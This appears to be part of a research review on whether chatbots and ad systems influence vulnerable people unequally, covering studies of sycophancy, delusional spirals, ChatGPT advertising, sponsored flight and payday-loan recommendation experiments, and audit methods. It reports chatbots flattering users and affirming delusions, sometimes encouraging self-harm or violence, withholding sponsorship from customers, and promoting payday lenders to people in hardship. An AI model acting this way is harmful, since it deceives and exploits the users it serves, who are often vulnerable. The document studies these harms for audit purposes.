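*The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions* (Dupré, 2026) reports on a research review that linked emotional relationships with chatbots to addiction-like attachment and worse mental health symptoms. The review also found possible benefits, including short-term reductions in loneliness. If both findings hold for the same people, a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation would reflect the reduced loneliness but not any later dependence.

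### What users approve of when they are vulnerable

The largest study of real conversations, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), comes mainly from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. It examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would distort someone's beliefs, replace their own moral judgement or lead them to act against their values. In some conversations, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or government agencies were conspiring against them. In others, it wrote romantic messages that users sent word for word, and some later regretted sending them.

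Severe risks of disempowerment were rare, and the most common, the risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, such as an acute crisis. The risk of disempowerment rose steadily with the user's vulnerability, and so did the share of risky conversations that showed signs of actual harm, such as the user expressing regret or acting on a false belief.

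Vulnerable people may have riskier conversations with Claude because they bring it riskier questions, rather than because Claude singles them out. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate disempowerment potential, compared with under 1% of those about software, and people in a crisis are probably more likely to ask about a partner than about code. One model also rated both the user's vulnerability and the risk from the same transcript, so a dramatic conversation might have scored higher on both.

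The study's findings on approval fit the theory better. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were below average when users had acted on Claude's advice or moral judgements in ways that seemed to conflict with their values, often because they had come to regret it. Ratings are therefore a particularly poor warning sign when users don't realise anything has gone wrong.

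Signs of vulnerability also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't tell whether users became more vulnerable, became more willing to talk about it, or were a different group of people. If vulnerable people now give a larger share of the ratings, training on those ratings gives more weight to their short-term preferences.

However, companies don't have to train chatbots on raw user approval. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that scores Claude's replies for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the kind developers use to supply rewards in training. They wrote 360 prompts likely to draw out disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each and used the scoring model to choose among them. The chosen replies were disempowering about as often as the full set. This suggests that training with such a model wouldn't push Claude strongly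 towards disempowering people, but wouldn't reliably prevent it either. The researchers did not test whether the scoring model favoured different replies for vulnerable users.

### Conversations with delusional users

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. Many came from a support group for such users, and all the logs showed signs of delusional thinking. The researchers used a language model to label 391,562 messages and checked a sample by hand. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o.

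More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. In 37.5%, the chatbot described the user or their ideas as having grand importance, for example by comparing a suggestion to a product worth billions. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages. Conversations also continued more than twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest, although people who were already attached may have both written such messages and stayed longer.

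The chatbot's replies to people in crisis were inconsistent. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or enabled self-harm in 9.9%. After 82 messages about violence towards others, it encouraged the violence in either 33% or 17% of cases (the paper gives both figures). One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

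These logs are the strongest evidence here that chatbots give dangerous replies to people in serious trouble. But the researchers chose the cases because something had gone wrong, so the percentages don't apply to chatbot users in general. Without a comparison group, the study can't show how much of the harm the chatbots caused, or whether the same chatbots would have encouraged a less vulnerable person in the same way. To test whether training on users' ratings teaches a model to single out vulnerable people, a company could send the same requests, with and without signs of vulnerability, to versions of the model from before and after that training.

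## What do chatbots do when they are paid to sell?

Training on user approval rewards a chatbot for pleasing the user, but advertisers pay for sales, which may leave the user worse off. In experiments where models were told to favour sponsors, most recommended an overpriced flight more often to well-off users than to poorer ones. But when the sponsors were payday lenders, nearly all the models recommended them to people in financial trouble.

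### How advertising reached ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the US on 9 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), adults on the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan see advertisements, while the more expensive plans have none. Each advertisement is labelled and separate from the answer, which OpenAI says advertisers can't influence. The system chooses advertisements based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their past reactions to advertisements.

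By October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns on ChatGPT's advertising service, which covered 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) notes that Google runs advertisements in its AI search summaries, while Anthropic has said Claude will stay free of them.

ChatGPT's advertising system now has most of what it would need to find vulnerable people without being instructed to. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that most campaigns either pay per click or optimise for an outcome, and that tools for reporting purchases back to the system have become important. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes how a language model infers what the user wants from several turns of conversation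 before an auction picks the advertisement. People also often tell chatbots about their debts, so the system would not need a proxy to identify who is in debt.

OpenAI's main protection is to keep advertisements away from certain people and conversations. It doesn't show them to users who say they are under 18 or who it predicts are under 18. At launch, it also ruled out advertisements near "sensitive or regulated topics" such as health and politics, but in April it stopped blocking them by default in conversations about medical, legal or financial advice. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated in November, still exclude conversations that reveal loneliness, grief, serious financial hardship or an unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT. The policies ban gambling advertisements and allow approved US companies to advertise personal loans case by case, but they don't mention payday loans.

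These exclusions work only if the system recognises the hardship. Someone who asks which lender pays out fastest may not mention the missed rent, and under the policy a passing reference to a problem doesn't necessarily stop advertisements. Marketing Brew's *ChatGPT is making room for ads from regulated verticals* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson gave general questions about exercise or diet as examples of non-sensitive contexts. A person with an eating disorder might ask such questions, although OpenAI bans advertisements for diet pills and detox programmes. AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Have Begun Showing Up For Logged-Out Users* reports that people without accounts have begun to see advertisements too. Age checks may be weaker for these users.

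The rules also exclude some useful offers. OpenAI doesn't accept advertisements for debt assistance or advertisements from government bodies, including those about public services. An approved lender could therefore advertise to someone who is short of money when a benefits office could not.

Outsiders can't easily check how well the exclusions work. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* reports that SE Ranking, which sells ad tracking, got an ad in response to 29% of the commercial healthcare prompts it tested. Those prompts were shopping queries, so the result doesn't show that ads reached the personal conversations OpenAI means to protect.

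### Who sees the advertisements?

People on lower incomes may see more advertisements in ChatGPT. Communicate's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes an audit that Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa published in August 2026. They ran 91 simulated accounts representing people of different incomes and races, and collected 3,602 advertisements. The odds of seeing an advertisement fell by 2% for each extra $1,000 of median household income, or about 18% for an extra $10,000.

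The researchers could not tell why some simulated users saw more advertisements than others. The users' conversations may have differed, or advertisers may have valued some audiences more. Most of the advertisements were for ordinary things, especially consumer goods, so the extra exposure isn't yet evidence of extra harm. Subscriptions create a simpler inequality, because people who can afford the Plus plan see no advertisements. Free users can opt out too, but they then get fewer messages a day.

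So far the advertisements are easy to tell apart from the answers, but advertisements inside an answer would be harder to notice. According to *LLMAdBench* (2026), the 179 participants in *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) often failed to recognise personalised advertisements embedded in a chatbot's replies, and sometimes preferred the replies that didn't disclose the advertisements.

### A flight that costs nearly twice as much

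*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested what models do when a sponsor's interest influences their answers. This is closer to the assistant on a travel or shopping site than to ChatGPT as OpenAI describes it, because the site's owner writes the assistant's instructions and earns commission on some of the products.

The researchers had 23 models help customers book flights. The instructions encouraged each model to favour certain airlines but did not require it. A customer asked for a recommendation on a fixed route and date, and the model had two flights to choose from. The sponsored one cost nearly twice as much as the other. The request included details, such as the customer's occupation, from which the model could infer their socio-economic status (SES). The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning level and SES, and picked the sponsoring airlines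 at random each time so that a model's bias towards an airline would not distort the results.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, models recommended it to high-SES customers 64.1% of the time and to low-SES customers 48.6% of the time. Only three models, all weaker ones, recommended it more often to low-SES customers, two of them by just one or two percentage points. Letting models reason before answering widened the gap, mainly because they then recommended the sponsored flight to high-SES customers more often.

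With equal numbers of each kind of customer, the low-SES group would receive 43% of the sponsored recommendations, an exposure ratio of 0.86. Critics of persuasive AI fear the opposite. But low-SES customers can still lose a larger share of their income. If the flights cost $700 and $1,300 and everyone followed the advice, low-SES customers would overpay by an average of $292 and high-SES customers by $385. With incomes of $30,000 and $150,000 respectively, the low-SES customers would lose nearly four times as large a share of their income.

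### How the models weigh the customer against the company

To find out what drove these choices, the researchers ran a further test in which they told each model the customer's wealth and the commission rate. They then fitted a model of choice to the answers. For a ticket k, the two sides' utilities are

customer's utility = Vₖ − cₖ ÷ w

company's utility = Bₖ + rₖcₖ

Vₖ is what the flight is worth to the customer, cₖ is its price and w is the customer's wealth. Dividing the price by wealth makes the same $600 matter less to a richer person. Bₖ is the company's basic profit on the ticket, and rₖ is the share of the price it earns as commission.

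The chatbot's own utility is a weighted sum of the two, with weight β on the customer's and γ on the company's. If the flights are equally good, bring the same basic profit and differ only in price and commission, most of the terms cancel. The probability of recommending the sponsored flight is then

P = σ(α + β(c_other − c_sponsored) ÷ w + γ × r × c_sponsored)

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and α is the model's tendency to recommend the sponsored flight apart from either side's interests. With the prices above, the customer's term is −0.12β for someone with $5,000 and −0.003β for someone with $200,000. If β is positive, meaning that the model gives weight to the customer's interests, this term therefore counts 40 times as much against the sponsored flight for the poorer customer. A 10% commission adds 130γ for either customer.

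Most models tended fairly strongly to recommend the sponsored flight. They changed how often they recommended it based on the customer's wealth, but responded less consistently to the size of the commission. Some already recommended it so often that a higher commission could hardly increase the rate.

The adjustment for wealth protects poorer customers less than it seems to. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa et al., 2026) repeated this test on GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model. At a 10% commission, the model recommended the sponsored flight to 10% of customers with $500, 70% of those with $5,000 and 88% of those with $200,000. Most of the increase is between $500 and $5,000, but a customer with $500 can't buy the sponsored ticket anyway. The model usually recommended that ticket to customers with $5,000, even though they would spend more than a tenth of their wealth on the price difference between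 it and the cheaper one.

Wu and colleagues found something similar across models. When customers could afford only the cheaper ticket, the sponsored recommendation rate fell to 21.4%. The researchers attribute this to models inferring that such a recommendation was unlikely to produce a sale. If they are right, the rate fell for a commercial reason rather than out of concern for poor customers. When customers could afford neither ticket, the rate was 31.5%, even though buying the more expensive one would have put them further into debt.

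### When poorer users get more of the sales pitch

In another experiment, the customer asked the chatbot to book a flight with a specific airline that was not a sponsor. The researchers measured how often the chatbot brought up a more expensive sponsored flight anyway. The table shows the rates for three models when they reasoned before answering.

| Model | Low-SES customers | High-SES customers |
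|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66% | 93% |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 53% | 31% |
| Qwen-3 Next 80B | 55% | 31% |

Llama and Qwen are open models, which any company can download and run in its own products. Both brought up the sponsored flight much more often with low-SES customers. When the models ran without reasoning, the gaps shrank to 13 points for Llama and 2 for Qwen, because both then brought it up with nearly everyone. Earlier models in the same families did not show this pattern, so a company can't assume that a newer version will treat poor customers as the old one did.

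The chatbots in this experiment misled customers mostly by leaving out information. On average, when they mentioned the sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time and left out the price 21% of the time. They made no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers.

### Payday loans for people in trouble

The last test replaced the airlines with payday lenders. A user in serious financial difficulty asked for advice, and the model's instructions encouraged it to promote well-known lenders when "doing so is necessary for the user's benefit". A model could therefore follow its instructions without mentioning the lenders, as Claude 4.5 Opus did in at least 99% of trials. The nine other models with reported results recommended the lenders at least 60% of the time, and GPT-5 Mini and Qwen-3 Next always did so when they used little or no reasoning.

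This looks inconsistent with the flight results, where most models recommended the sponsored option less often to poorer customers. One likely reason is that the flight task included a cheaper, equally good option. The borrower's request had no such alternative, and needing money urgently makes a lender seem relevant. A model that relies on relevance will then recommend the harmful product because of the user's hardship. The test included only users in financial trouble, though, so it doesn't show whether models recommend payday lenders more often to them than to financially comfortable users. Even if a chatbot treated everyone alike, its payday lender recommendations would mostly reach people short of money, much as the online loan forms described earlier do.

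Chatbots can also make harmful recommendations without a sponsor. Journalists have reported that chatbots direct gamblers to unlicensed betting sites. OpenAI's ban on gambling advertisements can't prevent this, because it applies only to ads, not to the chatbot's answers. Gamblers who have barred themselves from licensed sites may be especially likely to ask about unlicensed ones.

### A short prompt that removes the effect

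Maier and colleagues repeated the main experiments in May 2026 on ten open models and two older OpenAI models. The open models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials and the OpenAI models in 53.0%. All ten open models recommended it more often to high-SES customers, but the gap was statistically significant for only three individual models. In the payday-loan test, the open models promoted lenders in 958 of 1,000 replies, and the OpenAI models did so in all 200 of theirs.

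The payday figures may be too high because the researchers counted any reply containing a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", even if it warned against such loans. They checked 30 replies by hand and estimated the resulting error at below 2%, but 30 replies are too few to establish that. Even if none of the 30 had been a warning, the true share of warnings could be almost 10%.

The overall flight rate also depends on which model judges the replies. For the same replies from the open models, three judges put the sponsored rate at 47%, 65% and 71%. The researchers report that their estimate of α for GPT-3.5, 0.81, closely matches the original estimate of 0.86, but the two numbers may be on different scales. The 0.81 is in log-odds and corresponds to a probability of 69%. The original table seems to list probabilities, since it gives 0.00 for Claude 4.5 Opus with reasoning, which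 never recommended the sponsored flight to high-SES customers. A log-odds of 0 would mean that it recommended the flight half the time.

The replication's most useful result is that customers can counter the sponsorship themselves by adding a sentence to their message. The researchers tested a sentence asking the chatbot to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. With it, the sponsored rate fell from 46.9% to 1.0% in the open models and from 53.0% to zero in the OpenAI ones. The result held whichever judge did the counting.

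The table may matter less than the paper's title suggests. Another prompt simply told the chatbot to pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule and not to discuss sponsorship, and it cut the rate in the open models to 2.4%. The instruction to choose by price probably caused most of that drop. It would help less with a product such as insurance, where the cheapest option may be a bad one.

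Such a prompt also protects only people who know they need it. Maier and colleagues recommend teaching it in schools, but make an exception for harmful products. They argue that someone who urgently needs cash is in no position to compare offers, so the only protection is a model trained to refuse. They tried the prompts only on flights, so they did not test this claim. A desperate borrower might still benefit from asking for a table that included credit unions and hardship grants.

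### What training on sales might change

All these models were following a prompt to favour a sponsor, and none had learned from sales. The results therefore show how they behave by default when a company gives them that instruction, but not what a chatbot would learn if its training rewarded each purchase. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, and their defaults may differ.

In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou studied the effects of training more directly, by training language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% rise in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, even though the models were told to be truthful. As with training on user ratings, rewarding success with an audience made the models less honest. But these are averages over simulated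 audiences, so they don't show whether the models learned to deceive some people more than others.

To see what the earlier theory suggests about selling, suppose a chatbot is trained to earn commission, and each sales pitch costs the company 50 cents (an invented figure) because it annoys some customers into leaving.

| Pitch and customer | Chance of buying | Commission | Average gain per pitch |
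|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sponsored flight, well-off | 10% | $130 | $12.50 |
| Sponsored flight, less well-off | 2% | $130 | $2.10 |
| Payday loan, missed a bill | 20% | $45 | $8.50 |
| Payday loan, no missed bill | 1% | $45 | −$0.05 |

The chatbot would earn the most by pitching the flight to everyone, and poorer customers would then lose the partial protection they now get by default. It would offer the loan only to people who had missed a bill.

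## How can unequal influence be measured?

To find out whether a sales chatbot offers payday loans mainly to people who have missed a bill, a researcher needs to know who had missed one, what the chatbot offered each person and how much each person lost. The chatbot's owner has the conversations, the bank has the record of the missed bill, and the lender knows who defaulted. The researcher also needs to know what people would have done without the offer. Nobody has a record of that, so the researcher has to run an experiment to estimate it.

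### Choosing the groups and the harm

Researchers should choose the groups before they look at any results. Someone who makes 20 independent comparisons of identical groups, at the usual 5% threshold, has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" gap.

Harm should be measured by an outcome the system isn't already maximising. For a lender's system, this could be how many borrowers miss rent three months later, rather than the number of sign-ups, which measures the lender's success.

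With chatbots, the harm also depends on who reads the reply. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro general questions about health and money. Another model scored the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for a particular person described in a profile. For highly vulnerable people, the scores for the same answers fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). Including up to five facts about the user in each question didn't close this gap. An audit that scores replies without information about who received them will therefore miss some of the harm.

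The size of that gap is uncertain, because the researchers did not formally check the scores against human experts. A model may also mark an answer down only because the profile describes a vulnerable person. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) scores real conversations in a similar way, and its instructions allow the scoring model to take off a point for highly vulnerable users, so part of any gap measured this way would come from the instructions.

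### Estimating exposure, uplift and burden

The table gives an estimator for each quantity. A holdout is a random set of people from whom the platform withholds the message.

| Quantity | Estimator for a group | Data needed | Who usually holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure ratio | Share of exposures ÷ share of population | Delivery logs, group labels | Platforms have the logs; surveys, clinics or public records may have the labels |
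| Uplift per exposure | (Outcome rate among people eligible for the message − rate in the holdout) ÷ exposures per eligible person | Random assignment, delivery logs, outcomes, group labels | Platforms and sellers |
| Burden ratio | Share of losses ÷ share of population | Losses, group labels | Lenders, gambling operators and banks |

The exposure ratio depends on which population the researcher uses for comparison. If people in debt are 20% of adults and 30% of an app's users, and receive 60% of its loan advertisements, their ratio is 3 compared with all adults and 2 compared with users. The ratio is higher for all adults because people in debt are more likely than other adults to use the app.

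Meta offers advertisers a holdout called a Lift test to measure uplift, described in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025). Meta randomly assigns users to a test group or a control group, and both go through the normal delivery process. When a control user is about to see the advertisement, Meta swaps in the runner-up from the auction. The test compares all purchases in the two groups. Across 3,204 Lift tests, the groups were about as similar as random assignment should make them. The researchers, four of whom work for Meta, checked 86 characteristics, including age and past activity, but had no direct measure of debt or illness.

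A Lift test also counts people who never saw the advertisement, so a simple comparison of groups mixes uplift with exposure. Suppose 10% of people in debt see a lender's advertisement once, and sign-ups among everyone in debt rise by 0.4 percentage points. Among other people, 2% see it and sign-ups rise by 0.08 points. Dividing each rise by the share who saw the advertisement gives an uplift of 4 points in both groups, so the fivefold difference between the rises comes entirely from exposure.

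Meta's A/B tests compare two versions of a campaign without a holdout, so they can't measure uplift. The two audiences also differ, because the delivery system sends each version to the people it seems to suit. In 181,890 of these tests, 22% of the differences in audience characteristics exceeded a common threshold for a meaningful gap, compared with 0.16% in the Lift tests.

Researchers often report uplift as an odds ratio, the factor by which a message multiplies the odds of an outcome, as Akbulut and colleagues did in their persuasion experiments. But the same factor adds far fewer sign-ups in a group that rarely signs up, as in the student-aid example. Losses depend on the number of extra sign-ups, so percentage points are more useful here. Counting manipulative replies can't replace measuring uplift, because in Akbulut and colleagues' experiments the frequency of manipulative tactics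 did not consistently predict whether people changed their minds.

A lender can measure how much of each group's loss its messages caused by withholding them from a random sample of each group, then comparing money lost, rather than sign-ups, between people who got the messages and people who didn't. It has to follow everyone for long enough to include late fees and defaults.

### What concentration measures leave out

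Even without group labels, researchers can measure how unevenly losses are spread between individuals. The simplest way is to report the share borne by the top 1% or 10%, as in the gambling studies described earlier. The Gini coefficient uses everyone's losses:

G = ΣᵢΣⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| ÷ (2n²x̄)

Here xᵢ is person i's loss, n is the number of people and x̄ is the average loss. The coefficient is 0 if everyone loses the same amount and close to 1 if one person in a large group bears the whole loss. It can exceed 1 if some people win, so for gambling it is easier to interpret when calculated from stakes.

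Neither measure shows who the heavy losers are. If ten customers out of 100 lose £100 each and the rest lose nothing, the top 10% bear all the losses and the Gini coefficient is 0.9, whoever the ten are. Suppose that ten of the 100 customers are vulnerable. Their burden ratio is 10 if they are the ten who lost money, and 0 if the losers are ten rich hobbyists. A high Gini coefficient is still a good reason to survey the heaviest losers about their debts and health.

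### What each design can prove

| Design | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audit of ad delivery | Whether the platform's choices changed who saw an advertisement | Whether it persuaded anyone or cost them anything |
| Matched personas given to a chatbot | Whether signs of vulnerability change the replies | How often real users get such replies and what they do next |
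| Randomised holdout inside a platform | How much behaviour or loss the messages caused | Which groups the messages affected most, unless the platform has labels |
| Platform logs linked to surveys or clinical data | What different groups see and do in real use | Whether the system caused the differences |

The paired-advertisement audits described earlier use the first design. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses the second. It had a language model play 30 users, each with one of five psychological vulnerabilities, such as depression or mania, and one of six aims, such as getting permission for something risky. In 810 conversations with nine chatbots, the replies were most concerning for users with signs of psychosis or mania. They were significantly less concerning for psychologically healthy users with the same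 six aims. They also became more concerning as conversations went on, which a test of single messages would have missed.

These results don't show how often real users get such replies, because the simulated users had instructions to try to draw out unsafe ones. The healthy and vulnerable users also sent different messages. A stricter test would keep the request the same, add or remove one sentence that reveals the vulnerability, and hide that sentence from whoever scores the reply. Scoring would still be difficult, since clinicians' ratings correlated at only 0.41 with each other and 0.49 with those of the model that did the scoring.

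Researchers can study real use by linking chat logs to survey answers. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) matched the conversations of 766 people with their answers to a depression questionnaire. People with at least moderate symptoms talked to ChatGPT more about mental health and loneliness, particularly late at night. ChatGPT did not direct them to professional help more often than it did other users. These findings don't show that ChatGPT made anyone more depressed.

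Researchers can sometimes get logs without the company's help, as Moore and colleagues did by asking users to upload their conversations. But logs from people who report harm can't show how common that harm is.

The best evidence would come from combining a holdout with a survey about debt, health or loneliness. People should answer the survey before the experiment begins, or the messages might change their answers. Meta's Instagram study, described earlier, had this problem.

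### Changing only the objective

An outside auditor can estimate the effect of optimisation by running one advertisement to the same audience under two objectives. One is conversions, and the other is "reach", which tells the platform to show it to as many people as possible. The estimator is

effect of optimising for conversions = group's share of viewers under conversions − its share under reach

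Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, tested both objectives, conversions and reach, on Facebook with ads for pairs of similar jobs. One pair advertised delivery jobs at Domino's, where 98% of drivers are men, and at Instacart, where more than half are women. Under conversions, the audiences for the two jobs in each pair differed by gender in all nine runs, in line with the companies' existing workforces. Under reach, the gap was smaller for all three kinds of job, but it remained statistically significant in at least two of the three runs for each. Optimising for conversions therefore probably added to the skew, but it was not the only cause.

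This conclusion is only probable because the researchers ran the two objectives at different times and on different, though equivalent, audiences. A better test would randomly split one audience and run both objectives at once. The two Google campaigns that Corpus and Koenecke studied come closer to this design.

Reach isn't a neutral baseline either, because the platform still runs an auction and some people are still cheaper to show advertisements to. The comparison therefore measures the effect of switching from one objective to the other, not the effect of all the platform's choices.

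An auditor could apply this method to debt by running an advertisement for free debt advice, which wouldn't harm anyone who saw it. If people in debt made up 25% of viewers when the advertisement was optimized for reach and 45% when it was optimized for conversions, the change of objective would have raised their share by 20 percentage points. The smallest samples in the job study, about 340 views per advertisement, were enough to detect a gap of 7 or 8 points, and the whole study cost about $5,000 in advertising. Finding an audience whose debts the auditor already knew would be harder.

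### How averages hide small groups

Suppose a chatbot gives harmful replies half the time to 2% of its users and 0.1% of the time to the rest. The average rate is

0.02 × 50% + 0.98 × 0.1% ≈ 1.1%

If everyone uses the chatbot equally often, a random sample of 300 conversations will include about six from the affected group and about three harmful replies overall. A chatbot that gave everyone harmful replies 1.1% of the time would produce about the same number. But with the first chatbot, the affected group makes up 2% of users and receives 91% of the harmful replies, which is an exposure ratio of about 46.

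Group labels would help more here than a larger sample. With labels, an auditor would find about three harmful replies in the six conversations from the affected group, and probably none in the other 294. Without labels, the auditor could sample ten conversations from each of 300 users, and would typically find about six people with around five harmful replies each, while nearly everyone else had none.

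Comparing rates between groups takes many more people when the difference is smaller. To distinguish a rate p₁ from a rate p₂ with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, the number needed in each group is

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p̄ is the average of the two rates and the significance threshold is 5%. For rates of 10% and 15%, n is about 686. If the vulnerable group is 2% of the population, a study that recruits without screening needs about 34,300 people to include 686 of them. Screening doesn't reduce the number of people to contact, but most of them then only have to answer a short questionnaire. Recruiting through a clinic or debt charity is quicker, though people who have sought help may differ from those who haven't.

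Comparing uplift is harder still, because each group needs its own holdout. If a message raises sign-ups from 10% to 15% among vulnerable people and from 10% to 12.5% among others, the two uplifts differ by only 2.5 percentage points. Detecting this with the same power takes about 5,200 people in each of the four sets (a message set and a holdout for each group), including more than 10,000 vulnerable people. Fan and colleagues had 274 participants, too few to have much chance of detecting a difference this small.

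Platforms have much larger samples. The Lift tests that Burtch and colleagues examined averaged almost five million users, so a group making up 2% of users would contain nearly 100,000 people. That may still be too few for one campaign, since most users never see a given advertisement and few of those who see it buy anything. But Meta could pool the results of many campaigns.

### Wrong and missing labels

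Researchers who don't know people's traits often infer them. A common method in the US estimates race from a person's surname and address. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2025) tested this method on North Carolina voters whose race was on record. The study counted voters as Black if the method gave at least a 50% probability that they were, the threshold Meta uses. About 47% of the voters classed as Black were white.

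Errors like these hide real skew because they mix the groups together. With the study's error rates, if an advertisement's audience was 10 percentage points less Black than a neutral advertisement's, the measured gap would be only about 3 points. In simulations with about 650 views per advertisement, an auditor who ignored the errors would have missed real gaps of roughly 4 to 13 points.

The researchers propose a correction in which an auditor first measures the error rates on people whose race is known, then uses them to estimate how many people of each race saw the advertisement. In the simulations, this recovered the hidden skew. But it doesn't allow for uncertainty in the error rates, and it assumes that the platform responds to people's true race, not to the auditor's guess.

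That assumption could easily fail for vulnerability. Suppose an auditor uses late-night browsing as a proxy for loneliness, and the platform directs advertisements to late-night browsers. The auditor would find a large skew towards "lonely" people, even if many of them were shift workers. These misclassifications would exaggerate the skew instead of hiding it.

Inferring illness from what people write is unreliable too. Sehgal and colleagues tried to predict depression from the language of ChatGPT conversations. Given one person with at least moderate symptoms and one without, their model would correctly tell which was which about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

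Missing labels are a different problem because people without them, such as Google's unlabelled users, often differ from the rest. An estimate should therefore be a range. If a fifth of viewers have no label and 10% of labelled viewers are vulnerable, the true vulnerable share is between 8% and 28%. Corpus and Koenecke narrowed such a range by simulating the gender of unlabelled users under several plausible assumptions. Under most of these assumptions, their redesigned campaign still came closer to an even split than the original.

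### Simulated people who never walk away

Simulated users are cheap, and researchers can use them to test messages too dangerous to try on real people. But they don't make decisions the way real people do. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) compared simulated and real customers using 2,790 sales conversations from a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. At several points in each conversation, a model wrote the customer's next message, and Chen compared it with the customer's actual message.

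The simulated customers closely matched the people who eventually paid, but not those who didn't. Real non-buyers showed resistance in 25.1% of their messages, compared with 13.5% for simulated non-buyers. Where real people said they were busy and stopped replying, the simulated customers asked about the price. Telling the model that the customers it simulated could lose interest barely narrowed the gap in accuracy between buyers and non-buyers.

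This uneven error can distort comparisons between groups. If one group usually refuses and another usually accepts, a simulation may make the first group look too easy to persuade and so underestimate the difference between them. In a different setting, *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that tests with simulated users underestimated AI agents' performance on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately hard ones.

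*The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) raises the more basic objection that experiments on simulated users can be confounded even when the researcher controls the treatment. For example, a model told that a customer has received a payday loan offer may simulate a poorer customer than one told about an air-miles card, so the two simulated customers differ in more than the offer. Simulations are still useful for finding possible harms, but researchers need real people to estimate how unequal the harm is.

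### Vulnerability that changes by the hour

Someone whom a questionnaire classed as not vulnerable last month can still be vulnerable on a bad night. *Beyond Her* (2026), a study of role-play companion apps, found that the moods of psychologically vulnerable users varied more during use than those of healthy users. When vulnerability is temporary, counting hours makes more sense than counting people. Suppose 2% of the hours that gamblers spend logged in come straight after a heavy loss, but 8% of bonus offers arrive in those hours. The exposure ratio for those hours is 4, even if every customer receives the same number of offers over the month.

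An operator could measure uplift by randomising each offer instead of each customer. Whenever its system was about to send an offer, the operator would send or withhold it at random, then compare betting over the next few hours. Comparing the results after heavy losses with those at other times would show whether the same person is easier to influence after losing. But this would capture only short-term effects and would miss any part an earlier offer played in causing the loss.

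### Privacy law and access to data

Checking whether a system singles out ill people requires knowing who is ill. EU data protection law gives health data special protection, and Imana and colleagues note that traits a researcher infers may also count as personal data that requires consent. The study then leaves out people who refuse consent, who may be the most unwell. Telling the platform who is ill is also risky, because it could use that information for targeting. A university could instead hold the survey answers, match them with the platform's logs in a secure system, and publish only group totals.

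Privacy measures can also hinder audits. LinkedIn hides a viewer's location when two or fewer people from that place saw an advertisement. In the 2021 job study, the researchers therefore could not infer the gender of 31–43% of viewers. They recommend adding a controlled amount of random noise to the totals instead, because auditors can correct for it.

In the EU, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers a right to data from very large platforms and search engines, so that they can study "systemic risks", including risks to children. "Very large" means more than 45 million users in the EU and covers about 25 services, according to a talk by Katrin Weller summarised in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). The European Commission added ChatGPT to them in August 2026, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026). But it is listed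 as a search engine, so it isn't clear how far researchers' right to data extends to conversations that involve no search.

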